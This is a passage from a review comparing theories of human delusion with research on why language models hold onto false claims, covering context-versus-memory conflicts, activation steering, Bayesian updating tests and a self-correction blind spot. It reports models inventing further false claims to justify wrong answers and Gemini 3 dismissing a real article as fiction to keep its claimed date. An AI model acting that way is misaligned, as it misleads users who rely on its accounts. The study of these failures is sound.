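*Ketamine Effects on Memory Reconsolidation Favor a Learning Model of Delusions* reports a test of this idea with 18 volunteers. Ketamine is an anaesthetic that blocks NMDA receptors and can briefly produce experiences like those of psychosis. The volunteers first learned to fear a cue. Seeing the cue again later under ketamine left them with a stronger fear memory than seeing it under a placebo. The proposal predicts this result, but the sample was small, and a conditioned fear is very different from a delusion such as the belief that one's wife is an impostor.

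Even if the memory account is right, it may be less simple than it looks. *A cognitive account of belief* points out that the memory account starts from a single fault but still uses different mechanisms to explain how a delusion forms and why it persists. This leaves room for the rival two-factor theory, on which a separate fault in evaluating beliefs keeps the delusion in place. Harding and colleagues worry more broadly about the replies based on levels and on changes over time. With enough such additions, the framework could fit almost any result, and no experiment would count against it.

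### A fast guess and a slow correction

Harding and colleagues propose a different starting point for inference. They borrow it from hybrid predictive coding, a general model of perception that Alexander Tschantz and colleagues published in 2023. In the standard theory, the brain arrives at an interpretation by gradually reducing prediction errors. The hybrid model adds a fast system that has learned from past cases to go straight from an input to a likely interpretation. The slow process then starts from this guess and refines it, and the fast system learns from the result.

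Their illustration is a puzzle: if 2*x* = 20, what is *x*? Almost everyone answers 10. But 0 is also an answer if *x* stands for a missing digit, because replacing *x* with 0 turns "2*x*" into "20". Most readers never consider this because they assume the problem is algebra before they begin to reason, and checking their algebra will only confirm the answer 10.

A fast guess usually helps, but it can be wrong when the brain bases it on the wrong context. For example, someone who sees a bread knife in a friend's kitchen drawer might find it ominous, as it would be in a horror film. Background knowledge should correct that interpretation. In early psychosis, when prior beliefs are weak, the correction may fail even if the system that makes fast guesses is healthy.

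The slow process can also get stuck, just as someone descending a hillside in the dark by always stepping downhill may stop in a pit halfway down, where every direction leads up. Suppose a speaker makes a mistake during a talk and sees a colleague smile. "She is gloating" explains the smile about as well as "she is being kind" does. If the speaker settles on gloating, the fast system learns from that conclusion and starts closer to it next time. After weeks of this, each new smile immediately looks like malice, even though the slow process is working normally.

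This proposal would explain two features of delusions that the standard theory handles badly. A fast guess can supply a complete interpretation at once, which fits patients' reports of sudden revelation. The guess can also persist without the belief becoming more precise, because the correction starts in the wrong place. Harding and colleagues call the proposal preliminary and did not build a model of it.

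### A simulation with handwritten digits

Bednaričová's master's thesis, *Modeling Delusions Through Hybrid Predictive Coding* (2026), tested parts of the proposal in an artificial neural network. The network received images of handwritten digits, each with a signal that marked one of two contexts, which the thesis labels "benign" and "threatening" by analogy. It had to identify both the digit and the context. During training, the digit 3 appeared in the threatening context 90% of the time, and every other digit 10% of the time. The test used both contexts equally often.

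The revealing cases are the 3s that came with a benign signal. The signal was clear and remained in the input throughout, so the network had the evidence it needed. Yet its fast guess was "3, threatening" for about 42% of these images, and almost never the right answer. A hundred steps of slow correction raised this error rate to about 60%, and a thousand steps raised it to 75%. The correct reading stayed at or near zero. (In the remaining cases the network got the context right but the digit wrong.)

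Bednaričová then ran the slow process on the same trained network, starting from small random values instead of the fast guess. It read about 87% of the benign 3s correctly and made no context errors. The trained network could therefore reach the right answer, but not from the starting point it had learned. With larger random starting values, accuracy fell to 43% and then to 8%.

More correction didn't help because the prediction errors ended at almost the same level from either starting point. By the network's own measure, the wrong reading fitted the input about as well as the right one. With the learned start, the errors were already near their final values before correction began, so there was little left to push the network towards a different answer.

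Bednaričová also tried to reverse the bias by retraining the network on new data in which most 3s were benign. After one pass through the data, it did fairly well in both contexts, classifying 68% of benign 3s and 84% of threatening 3s correctly. But after five passes it had the opposite bias, misreading 82% of the threatening 3s as benign.

These results support the idea that a slow process can reinforce a bad guess, but they don't test the whole theory. Harding and colleagues consider weakened priors important in early psychosis, but the thesis did not weaken the network's priors, and the error persisted anyway. That fits the picture of a walker stuck in a pit better than the idea that correction fails because background knowledge has become unreliable. The network also received the context in its input, whereas a person has to work out whether a situation resembles a horror film.

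The network has a further problem as a model of delusion. It also misread the other digits in their rarer context, between 28% and 91% of the time depending on the digit. Such errors seem to be a normal result of lopsided experience, at least in this network. Everyone's experience is lopsided in some respects, so the simulation doesn't explain why most people don't develop delusions.

### Assumptions that protect a claim

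A person can also keep a false belief while weighing evidence correctly, if their other assumptions explain away the contradictions. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) illustrates this with the history of astronomy. When the orbit of Uranus departed from what Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and assumed that an undiscovered planet was responsible, which turned out to be Neptune. Urbain Le Verrier, one of the astronomers who had predicted Neptune, later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan. He died convinced that Vulcan existed, but there is no such planet, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the oddity.

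The general point is that evidence rarely contradicts a claim on its own. It contradicts the claim together with some auxiliary assumption, and either could be wrong. Let $h$ be the central claim and $a$ the auxiliary, and suppose the evidence $d$ shows only that they can't both be true. Gershman uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens for how much confidence in the claim should remain:

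$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{1 - P(a \mid h)}{1 - P(a \mid h)\,P(h)}\;P(h).$$

Suppose a man is 90% sure that an impostor has replaced his wife. He also assumes that an impostor would not know about their honeymoon, but the woman then describes it in detail. If he was 90% sure of that assumption, his confidence that she is an impostor should fall to 47%. If he was 50% sure of it, his confidence should fall only to 82%. In that case, he mostly rejects the assumption instead and concludes that the impostor found out about the honeymoon.

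The most powerful protective assumptions are about the source of the evidence. Gershman describes how campaigns against climate science and against research on smoking tried to discredit the whole "measurement device", so that nobody had to answer individual findings. *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis* gives a similar clinical example, a patient with Capgras delusion who decides that the people who contradict him are part of the plot. Sterzer and colleagues suggest that faulty prediction errors could themselves encourage such suspicion by making other people seem unreliable.

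Distrust of a source has a much larger effect than a strong prior. Suppose someone gives a false claim odds of 99 to 1 in its favour, and each new piece of evidence is five times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. If the pieces of evidence are independent, the odds fall to about 20 to 1 after one piece and 4 to 1 after two. After three they are 99 to 125, so the claim is slightly more likely to be false than true. With starting odds of 9,999 to 1, reaching that point would take only six pieces instead of three.

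Now suppose that all the evidence comes from one source, and that the person sees an 80% chance that the source is a fabrication. A fabricated source would produce the same convincing items whichever claim was true, so in that case they carry no information. After $n$ items, the odds in favour of the false claim are

$$99 \times \left(0.8 + \frac{0.2}{5^{\,n}}\right).$$

The person follows the rules of probability at every step. The first item lowers the odds to 83 to 1 and the second to 80 to 1. The odds never fall below about 79 to 1, however many more items follow. The person learns mostly about the source. After three items, the probability that the source is a fabrication has risen from 80% to over 99%.

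Evidence from separate sources can still overturn the belief, though slowly. If each source supplies one item and has an independent 80% chance of being fabricated, this takes 27 sources instead of three. But a patient who believes in a plot would not treat the sources as independent, because the patient thinks they are all part of it.

Gershman leaves open whether people reason this way, and the calculation doesn't explain why anyone would start with so much suspicion. But it does imply that resistance to evidence alone doesn't show that someone is irrational. It is also consistent with Gershman's advice that persuading someone may require changing their assumptions about the evidence as well as giving them more of it. In the single-source example, more items of evidence can change the person's conclusion only if the initial chance of fabrication is below about 1%.

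## The view that trained expectations outweigh evidence in the prompt

The predictive-processing theory suggests that a language model keeps a false claim because a correction in the prompt has less influence than the expectations the model learned in training, both about facts and about which words tend to follow which.

In *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*, Barros (2025) compares language models to the brain. Someone walking through a wood at dusk may see a figure among the trees because the brain fills in what the poor light leaves out. Similarly, a model that lacks a fact may invent something plausible. The essay reports no experiments, so evidence for the view has to come from studies of what models do when the prompt contradicts their training.

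### The pull of probable text

Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, gave Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model tasks with only one right answer. In one, the model had to decode "jogjefm" by moving each letter one place back in the alphabet. It decoded each letter correctly but then wrote the word as "infield" instead of "infidel".

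In another task, the model counted strings of identical letters. It favoured multiples of ten, got most other lengths wrong every time, and was right only 11.5% of the time. When the researchers added the words "do not rely on your prior knowledge", accuracy rose to 49.2%. The same words raised accuracy on forming acronyms from 12.8% to 46.3%, but on the cipher only from 31.9% to 34.5%. The added words contain no information about the letters, so the model must already have been computing more than its answers showed.

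The researchers also retrained a single layer of the model on examples whose answers did not appear in the test. Accuracy rose to over 99% on ciphers and acronyms and to 72% on counting. The gains were much smaller on tasks where no answer is especially common, such as multiplying three-digit numbers. This suggests that much of the improvement came from removing the model's bias toward common answers.

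The "infidel" error resembles the "seventeen" exchange, in which the chatbot spelled the word correctly and still gave the wrong total. But nobody corrected Llama 3, so it was not persisting in a false claim. These tasks also involve expectations about text, whereas a claim that the year is 2024 rests on an expectation about a fact.

### Recall and copying inside a transformer

To study conflicts over facts, researchers often put a false statement before a question in the prompt. For example, they write that London is the capital of Poland and then ask what the capital of Poland is. The model can answer "Warsaw" from its weights or "London" from its context.

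Nearly all large language models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to these numbers in two ways. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so a head can carry "London" from the first sentence to the place where the answer will go. Its feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time and seem to do much of the recall of trained facts, so they can add "Warsaw" even if it appears nowhere in the prompt.

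After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score $s$ for every token it could output next. The scores fix the odds between the two answers:

$$\frac{P(\text{Warsaw})}{P(\text{London})} = e^{\,s_{\text{Warsaw}} - s_{\text{London}}}.$$

"Outweigh" is a fairly literal description, because recall from training raises the score of one answer while copying from the prompt raises the score of the other. The answer with the higher score is more likely to be produced, so no separate step has to compare the two claims and choose between them.

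*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tracked how 31 models choose between an answer learned in training and a conflicting answer in the prompt. It converted the outputs of intermediate layers into scores for possible next words, as if each layer were the last. The scores for the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same attention head can favor the trained answer in one prompt and the context's answer in another. Earlier research had often divided these heads into "memory heads" and "context heads", each with a fixed job. They switched off individual heads in Gemma-2b, a small model from Google. Switching off one head raised the probability of the context's answer by 13 percentage points when the false claim was a single sentence, but lowered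 it by 17 points when a fluent paragraph supported the claim. Two of the four most influential heads reversed in this way. Switching off more heads also did not always have a larger effect. With the fluent paragraph, switching off the three heads whose removal most favored the trained answer raised that answer's probability from 3% to 24%, but switching off ten raised it only to 14%.

Later work has had more success with directions, which are patterns across the whole list of numbers rather than single heads. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, recorded a model's activations with and without a conflicting passage and took the average difference. Adding this difference at one layer pushed answers towards memory, and subtracting it pushed them towards the context. In one test set, the push towards memory raised the share of questions to which Gemma-2-9B gave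 its trained answer from 33% to 81%.

It may be easier to make a model copy from its prompt than to make it recall what it learned in training. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reaches this conclusion and also reports that the two changes depend on different layers. Making a model copy depends on middle to late layers, and making it recall depends on early to middle ones.

This view assumes that the model has retrieved the correction from the prompt. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes an internal signal that indicates whether the prompt contains anything worth retrieving, and suggests that it might act as a gate before the model weighs the evidence against its trained expectation. If the gate were closed, a model could keep a false claim even if its trained expectation was weak. The gate's role in factual conflicts is so far only a suggestion.

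### Learning from context as Bayesian updating

The contest between scores resembles Bayes' rule, which says how much evidence should change a probability. In terms of odds, the rule multiplies the starting odds by the strength of the evidence, so the logarithms simply add. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that learning from the context works approximately like this. Their formula for the odds that a model adopts some pattern $c$ after $N$ examples of it is

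$$\log \frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(\text{not } c \mid x)} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m.$$

Here $b$ is the model's initial leaning, which is negative if training has made the pattern unlikely. The number $\gamma$ sets how much the examples count, and $\alpha$ makes each further example count for less. The last term describes steering, where $m$ is the size of the push that researchers add to the activations and $a$ is its effect.

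The formula predicts that a model can seem unresponsive to examples and then change quickly. Suppose that $b$ is −6, $\gamma$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and there is no steering. The probability of the new pattern is 12% after 16 examples, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. Steering that adds 2 to the total would bring the probability to 50% after 16 examples instead of 36.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model up to 128 examples of an assistant answering yes-or-no questions as, for example, a narcissist or a psychopath would, and measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same way. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths they had left out when fitting it. The formula also worked on a task that swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences, so that the examples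 contradicted what the model had learned.

The fit is impressive, but it has four adjustable numbers and describes averages over many prompts, in models of up to 9 billion parameters. Taking on a persona is also different from conceding a fact. A model could learn from 100 examples to answer like a narcissist without changing any of its claims about the world.

Figures from Lou and colleagues allow a rough check using factual questions. They gave Llama-3.1-8B one, two, four or eight contexts supporting a false answer. The model gave that answer to 49%, 54%, 62% and 74% of questions respectively, while the share on which it gave its trained answer fell from 34% to 17%. The ratio of false to trained answers grew by a factor of 1.21 with the second context, by about 1.17 with each of the next two and by about 1.15 with each of the last four. Bayes' rule would give a constant factor for independent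 evidence of equal strength, and these factors are close to constant, with the slight decline that Bigelow and colleagues' formula allows for. Each extra context had very little effect, though, given that all of them directly contradicted the trained answer.

**Martingale tests** ask whether a system updates like a Bayesian without first deciding what its starting probabilities should have been. They use the fact that a Bayesian's expected future probability equals the present one:

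$$E[p_{\text{later}} \mid p_{\text{now}}] = p_{\text{now}}.$$

A forecaster who says 70% today but expects to say 75% after more thought should say 75% now. Individual forecasts can still move a long way, as long as nobody could have predicted the direction from the starting number alone.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Martingale Score*. A second model read each stage of a model's reasoning and estimated how probable the reasoning made the claim. The researchers then calculated how far the starting probability predicted the change. A perfect Bayesian would score zero, while a model whose 70% forecasts rose to 75% on average and whose 30% forecasts fell to 25% would score 0.25.

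The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about academic papers. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for contested opinions. Forecasts tended to be less accurate when scores were higher. Instructions to think critically made little difference overall.

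This is evidence against perfect Bayesian updating, but it doesn't support the view that models give their trained expectations too much weight. A strong expectation should make a probability hard to move, not make it drift further in the direction it already leaned. This drift would arise if the model produced arguments for its first opinion and then counted them as fresh evidence. The experiment also measured only the effect of a model's own reasoning, not how models respond to new evidence from outside.

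Other tests have had mixed results. He, Shirado and colleagues note that Falck and colleagues in 2024 rejected the hypothesis that learning from context is Bayesian, whereas Gupta and colleagues in 2025 found that models could overcome a biased starting point if they saw enough coin flips. Both results could be right if models approximate Bayes' rule when the evidence is simple and repetitive but not in other cases.

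### Context uptake

If trained expectations can drown out the prompt, it should be possible to detect this by removing the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes. Bhatt (2026), in *Case Study*, uses this idea to look for false answers in systems that retrieve documents. For a question $Q$, context $C$ and answer $A$, the context uptake is

$$U = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(A \mid Q, C)\,\|\,P(A \mid Q)\big),$$

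where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. In practice, Bhatt approximates it by the change in the log-probability of the answer the model actually gave. Suppose a model gives "2024" as the current year with a probability of 90%, whether or not its prompt contains a recent newspaper. The newspaper has had no measurable effect, and uptake is zero. If the newspaper raises the probability of "2025" from 5% to 80% and the model gives that answer, uptake is about 2.8.

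Bhatt treats low uptake as a warning that the answer came from training rather than from the document. On 200 test items, half of them false, a score that combined uptake with other signals ranked a random false answer as riskier than a random sound one about 80% of the time. Adding more signals and training a classifier raised this to 87%. Both figures depend partly on other signals, such as whether an answer contradicts paraphrases of its own claims, so they don't show how well uptake works alone.

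Uptake is a poor guide to whether a model's answer is true. It is low when a document confirms a right answer the model already knew, and high when the model accepts a false document. A more useful measure for studying persistence would be how far a correction raises the probability of the true answer, even when the model still gives the false one. If a correction raises the log-odds of the true answer from −6 to −3, for example, the probability rises from about 0.2% to nearly 5%. The model will still almost always repeat the false claim, but the correction has had an effect, and more evidence of the same kind should eventually change the answer. If the probability stayed at about 0.2%, the evidence would have had no influence.

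### Trust in the source

The nearest counterpart of precision, for a document or a user, is probably how reliable the model treats that source as being.

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, varied how authoritatively a prompt presented a false claim while keeping the claim fixed. One version said that the grass was definitely purple, while another called this an unverified rumour. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, followed the false claim in 90% of the authoritative prompts and 14% of the doubtful ones. Descriptions of the source's credentials, cited evidence and general agreement had related effects. But changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" made a difference of only about one percentage point.

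To look for the cause inside the model, the researchers first found directions in the activations that separated authoritative from doubtful wording, using prompts in which the context was true. In the conflict prompts, they then swapped the values along these directions between each doubtful prompt and its authoritative twin. This shrank the gap in behaviour by 68% in Qwen, 56% in a Llama model and 30% in OLMo-2-7B, while random swaps did almost nothing. A complete reversal of the gap would count as 200%, so each swap in Qwen transferred, on average, about a third of the effect of authority. This is still good evidence that the unedited model uses these values, which steering with an artificial push cannot show.

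Instructions about which source to use can have an even larger effect. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a one-sentence document containing a false answer to a factual question. When instructed to use only the document, all five gave its answer every time. When instructed to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the document's answer 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%. Two open models followed this instruction less often, with Llama 4 Maverick giving the document's answer 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%.

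Jeripity Venkata suggests that similar instructions could protect models against planted misinformation. But they could also make a model reject a true correction to something it learned wrongly, or to something that has changed since its training. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of football's World Cup. Argentina held the men's title from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that final needs to accept the result from its prompt, but it also needs to resist false claims planted in a document. A sentence about a final played after its training could be a true update or a planted falsehood.

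Training a model to be a better assistant does not consistently make it more or less likely to favour memorised answers over evidence in the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues found that, across six kinds of fact, the instruction-following versions of Ministral-3 gave the memorised answer 21 percentage points more often than the versions without such training, while those of Qwen3 gave it 13 points less often.

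The best everyday example of the problem is a model getting the year wrong. In November 2025, Gemini 3 insisted to Karpathy that the year was still 2024. This was a poor inference even before he offered any evidence, because companies release models months after the training data ends, and people use them for months or years after that. A model should therefore expect the current date to be later than the end of its training data.

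Distrust could then have kept the claim in place even if the expectation was fairly mild. Suppose a model assigns odds of 9 to 1 that the year is 2024 rather than 2025, and a 50% chance that a user who offers proof has made it up. Suppose also that a genuine article dated 2025 is a thousand times more likely to exist if the year is 2025, and that a dishonest user would produce such an article whatever the year. One article lowers the odds only to about 4.5 to 1, and further articles from the same user hardly lower them. If the article comes instead from a search tool that the model treats as 99% reliable, the odds move to about 10 to 1 in favour of 2025.

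This view could explain why Gemini 3 changed its answer once it had search, but the search may instead have supplied more or better evidence, or training may have rewarded models for using what their tools return. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving a model the same article, once in a user's message and once as a search result.

Gemini 3's response to the nonfiction article about 2025 also suggests that an extra assumption can protect a model's claim about the date from contrary evidence. The model labeled the article fictional in its reasoning, so nothing in the article could count against the year being 2024.

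### The missing counterpart of precision

The analogy with the brain is weaker at the level of mechanism. The brain keeps learning from its prediction errors, whereas a deployed model's weights stay fixed even when it predicts a user's next message badly. Its activations do change with every new token, so something like error correction could happen within a conversation, but none of these mechanistic studies identifies such a process or a quantity that scales errors by their reliability.

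The authority directions that Shih and colleagues found are the most promising candidate, because they represent something like reliability and affect the answer. But a direction learned from questions about colours closed only 9% of the gap on questions about what objects are made of, while a direction learned from the materials questions closed 57%. Values measured on colour questions transferred better, closing 68% of the gap when the researchers inserted them along the materials direction. So the models may use a similar signal for different subjects but encode it differently in each. Adding more directions strengthened the effect on new colour questions, but directions built from scrambled authority labels often worked as well or better, which suggests that the added effect was not specific to authority.

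Lou and colleagues found the direction using simple factual conflicts, and it also improved how models handled retrieved documents, long conversations and explicit rules. But precision should change how much each new piece of evidence counts, which is more than favouring one source by a fixed amount.

Their results with Llama-3.1-8B only partly fit this requirement. Increasing the number of contexts from one to eight reduced the share of trained answers by 17 points without steering and by 9 points with steering towards memory, as if that steering made each context count for less. Steering towards the context should then have made each one count for more, but the share of answers from the context rose by 19 points with this steering and by 24 points without it.

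There may also be no single balance between training and prompt. On their counting task, Zhang and colleagues tried a context-versus-memory direction from earlier research, which was designed to make a model accept a surprising fact. It did not stop the model from preferring round numbers. Accuracy was 9.5%, slightly below the unmodified model's 11.5%, and other strengths of the adjustment only lowered it.

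### Predictions beyond bias

The view that trained expectations outweigh evidence in the prompt makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. These predictions are more specific than the claim that a model is biased, which means only that its errors lean in some direction.

If trained expectations outweigh evidence in the prompt, claims that appeared more often in a model's training data should be harder to correct. Among the 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, 17 clearly relied more on memory for countries that people write about more. Larger models also tended to rely more on memory. But the effect of frequency disappeared in Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study. It may have been trained on so much text that it learned even the rare facts well, in which case frequency would no longer be a good measure of how strong its expectations were.

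Jeripity Venkata found the same pattern in newer models by using Wikipedia page views as a measure of familiarity. The models answered a question and then saw a false document that contradicted their answer. GPT-5.5 switched to the document's answer for 95% of the obscure subjects and 71% of the well-known ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched at almost the same rates as GPT-5.5, but Gemini 2.5 Flash switched about 95% of the time for both kinds of subject.

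These experiments mostly test whether models abandon true trained answers when shown false documents, which is the reverse of holding onto a false claim despite evidence. In a related test, Llama 4 Maverick followed the document 83% of the time when its own first answer had been wrong, compared with 57% when that answer had been right. That makes sense if models tend to be wrong about things they have learned little about. The view therefore implies that the most persistent false claims should be ones that were repeated often in training, such as popular misconceptions and outdated facts like the date and the World Cup champions.

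The view also predicts that changes in wording that carry no evidence should make little difference, but they can make a large one. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the same false statement in the prompt and asked for a country's capital with either a plain question or a sentence to complete that began "Of course". This changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital by up to 95 percentage points. Inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised one older model's use of the statement from 29% to 93%, and reduced it in several newer models. If each wording can freely change the weight a model gives to its training, the view can fit any result after the fact. It would explain these results only if weights measured in one set of prompts could predict answers in another.

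The view has more difficulty explaining the effect of a model's own earlier answer. When Jeripity Venkata showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the false document before it had answered, the model followed the document for 99% of the well-known subjects, but when it had already given its own answer in the conversation, it did so for only 72%. The document and the facts in the model's weights were the same both times. When Venkata instead told the model its previous answer in a single message, the figure was 91%. The view can explain these differences only by counting the model's reply as extra evidence for what the reply says, even though the reply came from the same weights and adds no information about the world.

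## The view that models fail to check claims they have already made

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more resistant to a false document after it had answered. This suggests that a model may also persist in a claim because it has already made the claim and doesn't go back to check it. The two-factor theory of delusion in psychiatry is similar.

### Two faults behind one delusion

According to two-factor theory, one fault gives a person a strange idea, and a second fault, in how they evaluate beliefs, keeps them from rejecting it. The standard example is Capgras delusion. Bortolotti and Miyazono explain that most people have a stronger involuntary bodily response to a familiar face than to an unfamiliar one, but people with Capgras do not. A man with the delusion sees someone who looks exactly like his wife, yet his body responds as it would to a stranger. The idea that she is an impostor would account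 for the mismatch.

The psychologist Brendan Maher argued that ordinary reasoning about a very unusual experience is enough to produce a delusion. Two-factor theorists disagree, citing patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. These patients also lack the stronger response to familiar faces but don't come to believe in impostors, so something else must be wrong in the people who do.

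Some theorists think this is a reasoning bias that leads the person to adopt the belief. Others think that adopting the belief is a reasonable response to the experience, and that the fault is in keeping it despite overwhelming evidence. For example, a woman with Cotard delusion, the belief that one is dead, agreed that dead people do not usually move or talk and that she did both, but she still believed she was dead.

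Supporters of the predictive-processing theory reply that one mechanism may be enough, since the stray prediction errors that create a delusion could also sustain it. They could also question the comparison between patients, since two groups that lack the same bodily response need not have the same experience. If brain damage also stops the patients without the delusion from registering that the response is missing, they have nothing to explain, and a single fault could account for Capgras.

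The evidence from patients therefore supports the idea of a separate fault in how they evaluate beliefs, but it doesn't measure that fault directly. Bortolotti and Miyazono think the two theories can be combined. Each theory may also be right about different patients, since two-factor theory has been most influential in the study of delusions with a single theme, while prediction-error theories mainly address schizophrenia.

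### An earlier answer as a reason to repeat it

In a language model, the first fault would be whatever produced the false claim, such as poor counting or an outdated fact. The second would be a failure to check the claim once it is in the context. The model would instead treat it as a reason to give the same answer again.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found early signs that models fail to check claims they have already made. ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then made further false claims to justify it. When the researchers asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%, so the models had often made claims that they could identify as false.

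Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested the effect of an earlier answer more directly. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities. A second message gave advice from a fictional model and stated that model's accuracy. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, contradicted it or was blank. The researchers showed Gemma its first answer in some versions and replaced it with "xx" in others.

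When the advice contradicted Gemma's first answer, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time if the first answer was hidden and 39% of the time if it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when the advice was blank. Showing Gemma its first answer also made it overconfident in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although this gave it no new information. When the answer was hidden and the advice was blank, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated.

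The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model. Gemma then changed the answer 33% of the time when it was visible and 31% when it was hidden. This is good evidence that the model favors its own answers, rather than repeating any answer it finds in the context.

Another test examined whether Gemma was simply copying its earlier answer. The researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and then replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it was shown its real answer. So it was not simply copying, and it did recheck the question, at least when the question was easy.

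Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma reacted too strongly to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other one. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 63\%,$$

so it should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's changes in confidence after contrary advice averaged 2.58 times the correct size. A change that large would bring the confidence in this example down to 37%, and the model would switch.

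Seeing its own earlier answer makes a model less likely to change it, while disagreement makes the model too ready to switch. The outcome depends on which effect is larger, which could help explain why the same model keeps some claims and abandons others. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep answers they could see.

However, the advice in this experiment was only a letter and an accuracy figure, very different from a document that refutes a claim. Sticking to an earlier answer can also be sensible. Gemma's first answers were right about three-quarters of the time, and a model that reached an answer through long reasoning may have good reason to trust it even if the reasoning is no longer in its context. This experiment involved no such reasoning, so seeing the answer should not have changed the model's confidence.

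### The self-correction blind spot

A model may also miss an error in its own reply that it would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by inserting the same error in two places. The model corrected the error when the user asked what 1 + 1 is and stated that the answer was 3, but it ended its turn without a correction when its own reply already began "The answer is 3".

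Tsui calculated what he called the self-correction blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}.$$

A model that corrects 80% of errors in a user's message but only 20% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that answer without extended reasoning, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

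Tsui had inserted most of these errors himself. When he took mistakes that models had actually made and attributed them to a user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct many of the others, so these figures are a minimum estimate of how often a model overlooks a mistake it could have caught.

The position of the error also differed between the two versions. A model can correct an error in a user's message at the start of a new turn, but it has to interrupt its own reply to correct an error there. The results therefore don't show whether the blind spot depends more on who made the error or on where it appeared. The prompts also contained no new evidence against the error, so Tsui measured a failure to check claims rather than persistence despite contrary evidence.

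Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word contains no information about arithmetic, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors. We would expect this result if the problem were that the models weren't checking their claims.

Tsui also took Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured the average difference in their activations between when the error was in the model's reply and when it was in the user's message. Shifting the activations towards the user-message pattern made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

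Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-14B can answer with or without such reasoning, and its average accuracy after an inserted error was 84% with reasoning and 12% without. The blind spot may therefore matter most when a model has to answer at once, as in a spoken conversation. That would fit the "seventeen" exchange, although Tsui did not test GPT-Live-1.

### How training could produce the problem

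A model could learn from ordinary text to be consistent even when that makes it less accurate. Published documents rarely state something in one paragraph and withdraw it in the next, because writers usually remove mistakes before publishing. A model trained to predict such text would learn that what follows a claim tends to agree with it. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it by changing the original training text.

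Tsui did test the next stage, in which developers train a model on examples of good answers. In several widely used datasets, the typical example contained no words that might signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets written by reasoning models, it contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets. The model's average blind spot fell by 76%, and on school mathematics problems it fell from 97% to 35%. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself.

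**Reinforcement learning**, in which a model is rewarded for successful attempts at a task, could make a model more or less likely to check its earlier claims, depending on what is rewarded. A model rewarded only for finishing the task may score worse if it stops to question a premise than if it carries on. But if the reward depends on a correct final answer, going back to fix a mistake can increase its reward. Tsui suggests that rewarding correct answers is one reason reasoning models correct themselves more. Neither his experiments nor the others described here test whether rewarding completion makes models less likely to question a premise.

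### Feedback that fails to correct an answer

If models hold onto false claims because they fail to check them, they should do so less often when something else does the checking. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues gave models up to ten chances to revise each wrong answer. After each attempt, GPT-4.1 mini compared the answer with the correct one and explained what had gone wrong. It also had the full solution when one was available. The researchers removed the final answer from the feedback so that the model being tested could not copy it.

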